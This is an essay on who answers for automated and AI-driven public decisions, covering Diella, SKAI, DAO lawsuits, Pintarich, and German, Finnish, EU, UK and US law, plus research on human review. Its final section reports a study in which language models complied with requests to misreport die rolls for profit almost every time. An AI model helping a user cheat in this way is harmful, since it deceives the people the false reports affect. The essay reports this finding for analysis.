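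Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of the decrees. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. As Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports, the majority described Diella as a platform that helps process data in public procurement and has no legal personality or capacity to act independently. The decrees had not made it a member of the cabinet. The court added that technology cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a power that the law gives to an official, and that responsibility always stays with the body or official who holds that power. On this reasoning, if Diella picks the winner of a tender, the public body with the legal power to award the contract must answer for the choice, whatever seal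 is on the document.

The court did not rule on whether a government may call software a minister. It found that the decrees concerned one person, the prime minister, and were not general rules it could review in this way, and that the members of parliament had no standing to bring a dispute over which institution holds which powers. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. According to *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), they argued that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions, and that presenting Diella as one was more than a matter of image. Tv Klan reported in *Gjykata Kushtetuese publikon vendimin e arsyetuar për ministren virtuale “Diella”* (2026) that Diella's appointment remains in force.

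The majority and the dissenters therefore agree that a person or public body must answer, but disagree about whether the title matters. The dissenters have a point, because a title can mislead the public about whom to question. The majority's rule also works only as well as the official can follow it. An official who cannot see why Diella selected a bidder would be legally responsible for a choice she could not explain.

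People with complaints about Diella have been able to find defendants. Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice Diella uses, says she agreed to this only for the services portal. She has sued the Council of Ministers, the prime minister, a private company and the state agency that built Diella, according to Newsit's *Αγωγή στον Ράμα κάνει η ηθοποιός πίσω από την ψηφιακή «υπουργό»* (2026). A court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella but let her case continue. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the same state agency is under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders. The people who build and run Diella may therefore still need oversight, even if Diella itself takes no bribes.

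### A vote on a Kazakh board

Kazakhstan's national wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave an AI system called SKAI a seat on its board in October 2025 as a "digital independent member" with a vote. BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026) reports that by early January SKAI had taken part in six meetings, each with three to seven questions on the agenda, and had voted in favour on almost all of them, as had the other members. If the other members always agreed anyway, SKAI's vote has never changed a result, and nobody has had to ask who would be accountable if it did.

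An association of minority shareholders asked the financial regulator whether SKAI's appointment was lawful. The regulator replied that only a natural person may sit on the board of a joint-stock company, state-owned or not. TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* reports that the regulator also said an independent director needs professional judgement and personal responsibility. The reply was an opinion on the law, and the fund's website still listed SKAI among its leaders at the time.

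SKAI's independence is also doubtful because the state owns the fund, and SKAI runs on a language model that belongs to the government's Ministry of Artificial Intelligence. A human director with such ties to the owner would hardly count as independent. If SKAI ever cast a deciding vote, it would be most useful to question the people who trained the model, wrote its instructions and chose the material it received before the meeting, but none of them holds its seat on the board.

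The fund's chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, predicted in January that AI would take part in 70% of management decisions within two years. The anti-corruption service detained him on 12 November 2026, and the government appointed a successor on 1 December. The case appears unrelated to SKAI, and Trend's *Former Astana mayor Zhenis Kassymbek takes helm of Samruk-Kazyna* (2026) mentions no link between them. Investigators can question Zhakupov and, if necessary, prosecute him, which they could not do with a program.

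### Organisations that run on code

Diella and SKAI joined institutions that already had people in charge, but a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that claims to have no one in charge. Its rules run as programs on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls, and people who hold its tokens can vote on changes. American courts have so far not accepted the argument that if nobody runs a DAO, nobody can answer for it.

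The founders of bZx, a service for lending and trading cryptocurrency, transferred control of it from their company to a DAO in 2021. A few months later, a thief tricked one of its developers and stole about $55 million. Users who had lost money sued for negligence. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), a federal court in California held that the users had plausibly described the DAO as a general partnership. Under Californian law, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners are partners even if they never meant to be, and each can be liable for all of the partnership's debts. The court let the claim go ahead against some holders of the DAO's tokens because holders could vote on how to run the service and what to do with its funds.

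The bZx DAO had by then renamed itself Ooki DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a federal regulator, sued it for offering leveraged trades without registering. The regulator said the founders had promoted the move to a DAO as a way to put the service beyond enforcement. It delivered the court papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. The judge accepted this because the DAO had clearly received the papers, and treated the DAO as an unincorporated association that could be sued under its own name. Nobody came to court to defend it. In June 2023 the court ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut down its website.

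In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), a man sued over the sale of tokens issued by Lido, a service for earning returns on cryptocurrency, after he lost money on them. Lido's side argued that it was not a legal entity that could be sued. Another federal judge in California found that the complaint described people running a business together for profit, so Lido could be a partnership. He let the claim proceed against three investment firms that had allegedly taken a real part in governing Lido, but dismissed a fourth because the complaint said too little about its role.

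The rulings on bZx and Lido decided only that the claims could go forward if the facts were as alleged, and Ooki offered no defence in its case. But all three courts asked who could change the code and who stood to profit. In List's terms, the Ooki court treated the group itself as the one that answers, while the other two treated the members as answerable for the group.

Holding members liable can be unfair. Summer Mersinger, a commissioner at the regulator, dissented from its approach because it counted people as members of the Ooki DAO if they had voted with their tokens. Someone who voted once against a risky change could then be liable for it, while a larger investor who never voted would escape. The judge in the Lido case took a better approach by looking at each firm's actual role. Since 2021, Wyoming has let DAOs register as limited liability companies, which protects ordinary members.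 A registered DAO must name an agent who can receive legal papers.

These cases count against Veitch's claim that autonomous software escapes the law, but they don't refute one of his examples, AI agents that run on a blockchain and control their own money and computing power. If such an agent had no token holders and shared its profits with nobody, a court would find no partners. The injured party would have to trace whoever released it, and anyone who wanted to avoid answering for it would have released it anonymously.

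## Whether the law requires someone who decides

Even if the benefits agency must answer for its software, a lawyer could ask whether the woman's refusal is a decision at all. Rights of appeal, time limits and duties to give reasons usually begin with a decision, and statutes often give the power to decide to a particular official. If the law recognises a decision only where a person has made up their mind, the automated refusal is not one. That might help the woman, because her claim would still be open. But it would hurt a claimant the software had approved, because the agency could tell him a year later that nobody had granted his claim and ask for the money back.

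### A letter that nobody read

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest on late tax. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. The request went to Ian Celantano, an official who had the legal power to grant it but wrongly believed that a more senior officer had to approve so large a sum. After speaking to Pintarich and the accountant, Celantano typed some details into a computer template, and the system produced and sent a letter that he had not read.

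In the letter, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, which it said included interest. The sum was slightly more than the tax alone. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office then kept treating his request as open, told his accountant that it had issued the letter in error, and in May 2016 cancelled only a small part of the interest. Pintarich argued that in December 2014 the office had already used its power to cancel the interest, and that it could not use it again.

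In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia ruled against Pintarich by two judges to one. All three agreed with him that the letter accepted the lump sum as full payment of both tax and interest. But Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to cancel the interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had reached a conclusion about when Pintarich should pay, but not about the interest, and nobody else had considered it. The two judges accepted that this might seem unfair, but thought such a situation was unlikely to arise often.

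Justice Kerr dissented. He agreed that officials usually think a matter through before they announce a decision, but he thought this might soon be "an artefact of the past", because departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He would have asked whether the office was following its normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. A letter in the Deputy Commissioner's name from the official handling the request would pass that test, while a tax demand from a dog catcher would not. He argued that without such a test, an agency could disown a decision just by showing that its official had meant something else.

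Kerr's argument about consequences is the stronger one. Requiring a mental process released the office from a promise on which a citizen and his bank had relied, even though the requirement seems to support the view that a person must decide. Engin and colleagues want a person in the decision so that the public has someone to hold to account, but here the agency benefited from the absence of such a person.

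The majority also did not hold that software can never decide anything. The case concerned an official who should have considered a request and had not, and the majority accepted that their test might not suit every issue. They did not disagree with an earlier ruling about a council that received two applications to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. By granting one, the council had decided to refuse the other, even if nobody had thought about the refusal separately.

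### Australia's missing framework

A parliament can avoid the problem by legislating that a program's output counts as a decision. Kerr cited an Australian statute on business names that already did so. Australian social security law similarly treats a decision made by an authorised computer program as a decision of the department's secretary. In Australia, the refused woman could therefore appeal against the secretary's decision, although the secretary knew nothing about her case. This extends the fiction behind *Carltona*, that an official's act is the minister's own, to machines.

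Such provisions are scattered across many statutes, with different safeguards or none. In 2023 the Royal Commission into Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for collecting welfare debts, called for a consistent legal framework. The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public on one between November 2024 and January 2025, according to its *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In July 2026 ministers were still promising to "develop a framework" in the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*.

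Legislators have meanwhile dealt with individual programs as complaints arose. Since November 2025, human assessors have collected information about every older person assessed for care, but a tool has decided their level of funding. According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, some people whose health had worsened received less support, and the assessors could not override the result. The department received 834 requests for internal review.

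Kate Chaney MP, in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), cites the aged-care tool as a reason for the private member's bill she introduced on 7 September 2026. The bill would require human oversight of high-risk decisions, with a power to override them, and a right to fast review. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a machine-written summary, it would also prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions. Chaney is an independent, so she needs the government's votes to pass the bill in the lower house.

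The government has been moving the other way on disability support. In July, iTnews reported that its bill to change the National Disability Insurance Scheme would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations". The bill's explanatory memorandum defined these as including exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind. A state of mind is roughly what the majority could not find in Celantano, and the drafters proposed to supply it by definition. Parliament passed the bill on 19 August 2026, according to the NDIS, and the governor-general signed it the next day.

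The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing makes the power sound more modest in *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), mentioning administrative tasks such as processing claims and payments. An amendment also requires the head of the agency to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. The Human Technology Institute (2026), a research centre in Sydney, criticised the automation of evaluative decisions and what it called hidden limitations on review. The second criticism is more serious for anyone who favours system-level accountability, because a program that exercises discretion might be tolerable if a tribunal can examine each result, but much less tolerable if the same statute makes that examination harder.

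Seven days' notice is better than what most agencies have offered. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that the privacy regulator examined 23 federal agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so. From 10 December 2026, organisations must state in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decision a computer program makes or helps to make. The regulator published its guidance on this duty in OAIC's *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026). The disclosure may show a claimant that software refused her claim, but the duty does not settle whether software should have been allowed to refuse it.

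### Discretion as the limit in Germany

German lawyers faced a problem similar to the one in *Pintarich*. Some doubted whether a decision that no official had willed could be an administrative act, which is German law's term for a binding official decision in an individual case. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, removed most of the doubt. It allows an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

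Under section 35a, software may not exercise discretion or a margin of assessment. Discretion here means choosing what to do once the facts are clear. If a law provides that an office "may" close a restaurant for breaking hygiene rules, somebody has to decide whether closure is the right response. A margin of assessment is a limited freedom to judge whether a legal condition is met, as when examiners mark an oral exam. Courts check such judgements only in part.

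The word "income" gives officials neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. It may be hard to apply to several months of overdue wages, but German courts would treat the question as having a right answer that they can work out themselves. Engin and colleagues reserve for people the cases that rule-writers could not specify in advance, whereas section 35a reserves the choices that a legislature has deliberately left to officials. Under German law, software can therefore decide an unforeseen case about the meaning of a word, and a court can correct the decision afterwards.

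Under a related provision, an authority that uses an automated process must consider relevant information from the person concerned that the process would miss. If the woman had sent her payslip, the agency would have had to consider it. But she would have needed to know that the payslip mattered, and the agency may never have asked for one on its form.

In practice her claim would come under the separate code for social benefits. That code allows a fully automated decision if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case, and the provision does not expressly ban discretion. The tax code contains a similar rule, but it also lets taxpayers prompt a human review. An explanation written in a free-text field of the return gives the tax office a reason to have an official look at it, even if the software has flagged nothing unusual.

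New Zealand has adopted a similar limit for welfare. The ministry will automate decisions that are straightforward and do not require discretion, according to the New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026). In Australia, OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) warns officials planning new laws that Senate committees check whether automated decisions would be discretionary or evaluative, and whether a system would apply fixed criteria inflexibly to cases that should each be decided on their merits. The disability scheme bill shows that a government with enough votes can still pass a bill despite these checks.

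German law therefore supports a narrow form of the view that a person must decide. Its general rule reserves decisions that involve a real choice for officials, and it relies on an answerable authority and the courts for the rest. As with the revised view of the core, a legislature can open more decisions to software by making its rules more rigid, in this case by replacing "may" with "must".

### The official whom Finland could not find

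Finland's objection to automated decisions was about responsibility rather than discretion. Section 118 of its constitution makes officials responsible for the lawfulness of their official acts. Anyone harmed by an unlawful act may demand that the official be punished, and may claim damages from the official or the public body. Criminal liability for breach of official duty is a normal part of Finnish administration, so it matters a good deal who performed the act.

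When the government proposed in 2018 and 2019 to let the immigration service automate decisions, parliament's Constitutional Law Committee objected that the law did not make clear who would carry this responsibility. The committee wanted general legislation on automated decisions before other agencies followed. In November 2019 a deputy parliamentary ombudsman criticised the tax administration, which had long issued automated assessments without an adequate basis in law for doing so or for saying which official was responsible for them.

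Finnish legislation that took effect in May 2023 makes people responsible for the work they do before and after the software decides, rather than requiring an official to approve every case. People must write the processing rules in advance, based on the law. The authority must test the system, monitor its quality and correct errors. It must also adopt a formal decision to put the automated procedure into use, which records who is responsible for what. An official is liable for her own part in this work. If she carelessly approves a rule that counts every bank credit as regular income, she commits the breach when she approves the rule, however many claimants it later affects.

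The legislation also allows agencies to automate a decision only if nothing in the case calls for individual consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. People have to write the decision rules beforehand, so an agency cannot decide cases with a model that learns patterns from past data. A private person who is refused must also be able to ask for reconsideration free of charge, and the agency may not automate that reconsideration.

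Finnish law is the clearest legal support for system-level accountability. Finland's constitution is stricter than most in requiring an answerable official, but the legislature concluded that it could meet this requirement without a person deciding each case. To do so, it abandoned the idea that responsibility must follow the individual decision. Finland excluded learning machines, so the people who wrote the rules did have control, and Matthias's objection that nobody controls what a learning machine does next would not apply.

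The scheme can still leave a culpability gap. If the official who approved the income rule had tested it carefully, she would not have breached her duty, and the woman would have nobody to prosecute. The authority, however, would still have to reconsider the claim and pay what it owed.

The limits offer some reassurance to those who believe in a non-delegable core, because cases that need individual consideration stay with people. But the authority decides in advance which cases those are. If its officials had never thought about overdue wages, they would not have put them on the list of those cases, and the woman would have had to rely on the reconsideration.

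### The European right against automated decisions

Both countries must also comply with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises the decision.

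Governments mostly rely on the last exception. The authorising law must contain suitable measures to protect people's rights, but Article 22 does not list them. It expressly gives people the right to have a person intervene, to put their view and to contest the decision only when the decision rests on contract or consent. A bank customer therefore has a clearer textual right to human intervention than a benefit claimant whose parliament has authorised the software. However, a legislature that gave claimants no such right might struggle to show that its safeguards were suitable.

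Another difficulty is the word "solely", which *The Inscrutable Code?* calls problematic because a decision could fall outside the rule if a person played a minimal part in it, even with no realistic chance of changing the outcome. An agency could pay an employee to press a button and claim that the software had only advised her.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with one form of this evasion in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023). SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the company how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the lender could say that a person had decided, SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing, and nobody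 would owe the customer the protection of Article 22. The court also read the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

In *Pintarich*, the Australian majority held that there was no decision because no person had reached a conclusion. The European judges in *SCHUFA* treated a computer-generated number as the decision because it had settled the outcome. The courts were answering different legal questions, since Article 22 protects people from automated decisions and does not determine which official acts are valid. But the European approach is the better guide to accountability, because it identifies the step where a change would have helped the customer and gives organisations no advantage for leaving human judgment out of the process.

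*SCHUFA* suggests that Article 22 could apply to a risk score that a benefits agency bought from a supplier if the agency's staff nearly always followed the score, even if an official signed the final decision.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court considered what people can find out about such a decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment had rated her a poor credit risk. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court held that the company must explain, in a concise and intelligible way, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation would be enough. It might be enough to tell her how the result would have changed if her data had been different.

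That last suggestion is the kind of counterfactual explanation that Pamuk distrusts, and it would not help the refused woman. The court's main requirement would be more useful to her, because an account of how the agency actually used her data would have to show that it had counted overdue wages as regular income.

The court also held that a claim of trade secrecy does not automatically settle the matter. The company must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the individual's. This would have helped the woman in the version of her story where the supplier hides its test results, if she had known enough to ask.

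In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of a package to simplify digital law. The new text would drop the wording of a right not to be subject to automated decisions and list the conditions under which organisations may make them. It would also make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, must both approve the proposal, and either can seek changes. The new text would matter most to banks, insurers and online businesses. Little would change for a benefits agency, because the exception for decisions authorised by law would remain.

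Article 22's general rule against purely automated decisions that matter to people resembles the non-delegable core. Its exceptions bring it much closer to the opposing view, especially for governments. Even for the gravest kinds of decisions, the article does not always require a person to decide.

### Meaningful involvement in Britain

In Britain, the Social Security Act 1998 made automated benefit decisions valid by allowing the minister's decisions to be made by an official or by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". Under this system-level accountability, the refusal of the woman's claim would count as a decision, and an official would be responsible for the computer but not for having considered her claim.

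Data protection law adds a separate set of safeguards. Britain kept Article 22 when it left the European Union, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with provisions that took effect in February 2026. They apply to significant decisions in which there is "no meaningful human involvement". Organisations may now generally use software to make such decisions if they tell the people affected and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits, close to the old rule, still apply to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health information. A claim for disability benefit would usually involve such data, while a claim that depends only on wages might not.

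"Meaningful" is an improvement on "solely", since an employee who presses a button without looking at the file would hardly satisfy it. The Act does not fully define the word, but organisations must consider, among other things, how far they reached the decision by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The minister may also make regulations, with parliament's approval, that declare certain kinds of involvement meaningful or not. This power could clarify the law, but it also allows a government that runs many automated systems to lower the standard those systems have to meet.

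Under this test, the refused woman has these particular rights, including the right to human intervention, only if no official was meaningfully involved in the decision. If one was, the law assumes that she has already had human intervention. The agency therefore has an interest in describing its staff as meaningfully involved, and the claimant, who has seen only a letter, would find it hard to show otherwise. Whether a person or a system refused her, she would still have the ordinary right to ask the agency to reconsider and then to go to a tribunal.

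*The Inscrutable Code?* doubts that there is a sharp line between human and automated decisions. It describes a range of arrangements, from software that offers an official several options, through software that acts unless someone stops it, to software that acts alone. It also argues that a person allowed to consider only a fixed checklist decides much as a computer would. For judicial review, the article proposes auditing algorithms as part of the duty of candour, which requires public bodies to be open with the court about the facts. Judges would then have better evidence than the agency's own description of what its staff do.

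British law therefore supports the system-level view more clearly than EU law does. It accepts the computer's decision as valid, names someone responsible for the computer, and for most decisions lets people ask for human involvement as a safeguard.

### A superior who can reverse the decision

American constitutional law offers another possibility, which is to let others make a decision but require someone with the power to overturn it. The Supreme Court's ruling in *United States v. Arthrex* (2021) is about human officers, so it can apply to software only by analogy. A competitor challenged a surgical device patent held by Arthrex, a medical device company, and a panel of three administrative patent judges found the patent invalid. The Secretary of Commerce had appointed the judges, but nobody in the executive branch could review their final decision.

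The Constitution distinguishes principal officers, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent, from inferior officers, whom Congress may allow a head of department to appoint. Inferior officers need superiors who direct and supervise them. The Court held, five to four, that the patent judges' unreviewable power was too great for inferior officers. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the President is accountable for how the executive branch uses its power, and that this accountability fails if no properly appointed superior can correct a decision made in the branch's name.

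The Court held that the director of the Patent Office, a principal officer whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent and can dismiss, must have the power to review the panels' decisions but does not have to use it in every case. It sent Arthrex's case back so that the director could consider rehearing it. The post was vacant, and an official standing in for the director declined to rehear the case. In 2022, an appeals court upheld the official's authority to make that decision.

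By analogy, an agency could let software decide benefit claims as long as the agency's head could reverse any refusal and an elected politician could dismiss her. Engin and colleagues demand both someone whom others can sanction and a person who takes part in making the decision. Like the minister at the top of the staffed office, the agency's head would meet the first demand but not the second.

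The analogy has a serious limit, because a power to reverse decisions protects people only if someone has the time and information to use it. Three patent judges had studied Arthrex's case and written reasons that a director could read. The head of a benefits agency who received a million outputs, each with a line in a log, would have the same legal power but far less information for reviewing them. Even in the *Arthrex* litigation, the company won the constitutional argument, but the official standing in for the director would not reopen its case.

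### The legal regimes compared

| Legal system | Must a person decide? | Who answers? | What remedy exists? | Position it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | *Pintarich* required a mental process for that decision, but statutes can treat a program's output as a decision | The agency or official to whom the statute attributes the decision | Internal review, tribunals and courts, depending on the statute; a general framework is still only planned | Mixed: the ruling leans towards a human decider, the statutes towards system-level accountability |
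| Germany | Yes, under the general rule, where there is discretion or a margin of assessment; tax and social benefits have their own rules | The authority that issues the act | Administrative objection in many cases, then the courts | A narrow core for people, system-level accountability for the rest |
| Finland | Only where a case needs individual consideration | Officials, for their own part in writing, approving and monitoring the system; the authority for the result | Free reconsideration, which may not be automated, then the courts | System-level accountability, with personal liability |
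| European Union (Article 22) | In principle for significant decisions, unless contract, consent or law provides an exception | The organisation that controls the use of the data | An explanation; human intervention where contract or consent applies; safeguards set by law in other cases | A human decider as the starting point, system-level accountability through the exceptions |
| United Kingdom | No for most decisions, with stricter limits for sensitive data | The minister and, for benefits, the official responsible for the computer | Human intervention on request; reconsideration and a tribunal for benefits | System-level accountability with an individual remedy |
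| United States (*Arthrex*, on human officers only) | A superior must be able to review the final decision but need not make it | A superior officer whom the President can remove | A request for the director's review, then an appeal to the courts | System-level accountability, by analogy |

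## Whether a human reviewer makes a decision accountable

Governments that automate decisions often promise human review, meaning that a person checks or approves a machine's output before or after it takes effect. European and British law both treat this as a safeguard. Suppose the benefits agency responds to complaints by adding human review. The software now only recommends refusing the woman's claim, and the claim isn't refused until an official clicks "approve". A tribunal can again question someone about her claim, but what it can learn from the official depends on what the official was able to do before approving the refusal.

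### Sixty-three seconds

*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) defines human intervention as mediation by someone with the competence and authority to change the machine's output. By this definition, the official must know that overdue wages can arrive in a lump sum, and she must be free to reject the recommendation. If she needs her supervisor's signature to overrule the software but not to agree with it, she has less authority than she appears to have.

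The reviewer also has to see the payslip or be able to ask for it, because the bank record on her screen supports the refusal. And she has to write down her reasons when she decides, since she may not remember them when a tribunal asks.

All of this takes time, which is the easiest condition for an outsider to check. An official who reviews 400 cases in a seven-hour day has

7 × 60 × 60 ÷ 400 = 63 seconds

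for each, if she takes no breaks. She can confirm that a large credit reached the woman's account and that the total is over the limit. She can't ring the employer.

If she needs ten minutes to review a file properly, she can review 42 a day. At that pace, an agency that makes a million decisions a year would need about 108 reviewers, each working 220 days, instead of 11. If it reviewed only refusals, and these were a fifth of all decisions, it would need about 22, which is not an unreasonable number for a national benefits office.

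Hurried review may not even reduce the number of mistakes. If the software gets 2% of its decisions wrong, the official's 400 cases contain eight errors. Suppose she catches four of them but wrongly overrules the software in 1% of the other 392 cases. She has removed four errors and added about four, so the agency makes about as many mistakes as it would if she approved everything. If she reviews only refusals, the errors she adds are wrongful payments, which most claimants would mind less than wrongful refusals.

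### Whether reviewers notice mistakes

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents that call for a person to oversee an algorithm's individual decisions. Of these, 23 were laws or bills, eight were guidance, and ten concerned American risk assessment tools in criminal justice and child welfare. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. Washington State lets agencies use facial recognition for some high-impact decisions if those decisions receive "meaningful human review".

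The drafters invoked rights and dignity but rarely cited evidence that people can do what the policies require. Green concludes that most research suggests they can't do it reliably. Green argues that the policies make matters worse, because an agency can defend a bad tool by pointing to the person who checks it. Green found the documents by searching for recent legislation and reading academic work and news, so the survey is better evidence of how lawmakers reason than of how common each type of rule is.

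Part of the worry is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite warning signs from other sources. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for it in three Dutch experiments, published in 2023. In the first, 605 people received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Those told that the prediction came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those told that it came from a human expert.

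The second experiment, with 904 people, gave the same result and also tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. The researchers varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. But the researchers found neither bias when they ran the experiment with 1,345 civil servants. They suggested that a recent Dutch scandal over childcare benefits had made officials more alert to discrimination.

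These results compare deference to a machine with deference to an expert, and people may defer too much to both, so they don't show that automation bias is a myth, as some claim. They do show that a biased reviewer can undo the impartiality an agency hoped to get from software. If the official checks refusals more carefully for claimants she finds sympathetic, more of the remaining errors will affect other claimants.

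In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied real decisions by child welfare staff in Allegheny County, whose software had shown them some wrong risk scores because of a technical fault. The staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. This counts against the strongest version of Green's conclusion. But these workers had other evidence, including what the caller had told them about the child, while the benefits official has only the bank data that caused the software's error.

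Labelling advice as machine-generated may not make officials more cautious about following it. In a laboratory experiment published in 2024, Leib and colleagues found that advice encouraging dishonesty increased dishonest behaviour by about 15%, and that telling people whether an AI or a human had written the advice made no difference. Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025), in *Replication Report*, reproduced the main results computationally, which supports the analysis but doesn't test the effect on new participants. The experiment was about lying for money, so it provides little direct evidence about how officials check benefit files.

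### Approving what others have drafted

An official with ten minutes, good training and full authority can still lose control of the decision if someone else chooses what she reads. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) illustrates this with the history of imperial China. Niu distinguishes *auctoritas*, the right to decide, from *potestas*, the capacity to process the information that governing requires. Emperors always had *auctoritas*, but they could not read every report from a large territory, so much of their *potestas* passed to the people who sorted the papers and drafted the replies.

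Tang emperors who found the civil service too slow used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military orders. The eunuchs came to decide which reports the emperor saw first and which could wait. They could govern a good deal by choosing what he paid attention to, and did not always need to falsify anything.

Niu also gives an example from the third century BC, when the Qin chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. Some officials agreed with him, some kept quiet, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later had those who said "deer" prosecuted. In Niu's reading, he wanted to find out who would contradict him and to show the rest that they would be punished if they did, not to fool anyone about the animal.

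Both mechanisms have ordinary modern equivalents. The agency's software may choose which documents to show the official, summarise them and draft the letter. The summary reads "regular income above limit", and the payslip, if the woman sent one, is in an attachment that the summary doesn't mention. The agency may also ask the official to justify every decision that differs from the software's draft, and count those decisions against her at the end of the year. The official still has the right to decide, but approving a finished draft is less work than reconstructing the file behind it.

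Niu's trap differs from the accountability-capability paradox, in which officials defer to a system because it has become too good to second-guess. An official can fall into the trap even if the system is mediocre, as long as checking it takes a lot of work.

Tech Policy Press adds that many troubling outcomes occur when a system works as its designers intended. If an agency's rule on income is mistaken, a reviewer who checks whether the software applied it will find that it did, and her job may not include questioning the rule.

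Ministers have always signed papers that other people drafted, but one of several drafters might tell the minister what a paper left out. A single program that summarises every file leaves out the same thing each time.

Niu also compares countries between 2016 and 2024 and finds that those with more capable and more digital administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. Niu takes this to be consistent with capable governments handling failures internally before the public hears of them, but it is equally consistent with those governments making fewer mistakes. Niu does not claim to have measured how safe the systems are. The historical cases are more useful here than the statistics because they show how an official can keep her title while no longer exercising her own judgement, though they don't show how often this happens.

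### Asking a machine to cheat

If much of the judgement lies with the people who instruct the software, their behaviour when giving instructions matters. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this with a game in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). A participant rolls a die ten times and reports each result, earning from one cent for a one to six cents for a six. Nobody else sees the rolls, so participants can earn more by lying.

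In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine report for them. Those who used a machine instructed it in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each roll, such as "if the die shows 2, report 6". Others chose a set of example reports for the machine to learn from, which could be honest, partly dishonest or all sixes. The rest turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second study, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate and had very similar results.

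| How the participant gave the instruction | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls without a machine | About 95% |
| Wrote an explicit rule for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose the training examples | About 50% |
| Set a goal on a dial | About 15% |

The researchers think that vague instructions make cheating feel less wrong, since people don't have to spell out the lie. The comparison between the methods is a little rough, because a dial with seven positions makes it easy to favour profit slightly, whereas someone writing rules has to type a false number. But the pattern also held for the size of the reported rolls. The researchers had not expected so many people to cheat with explicit rules.

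Delegating to a machine did not always make people more dishonest. When 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. There was no evidence that they asked for more cheating from a machine than from a person.

The larger difference was that people refused to cheat more often than the models did. The researchers recruited 975 people and paid them to follow the instructions, but many still reported honestly when asked to cheat as much as possible. Given such requests, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79%. Adding a message that expressly forbade misreporting reduced cheating more than a general reminder about fairness, but usually did not eliminate it. Developers have since replaced all four models, so these figures may not apply to current ones.

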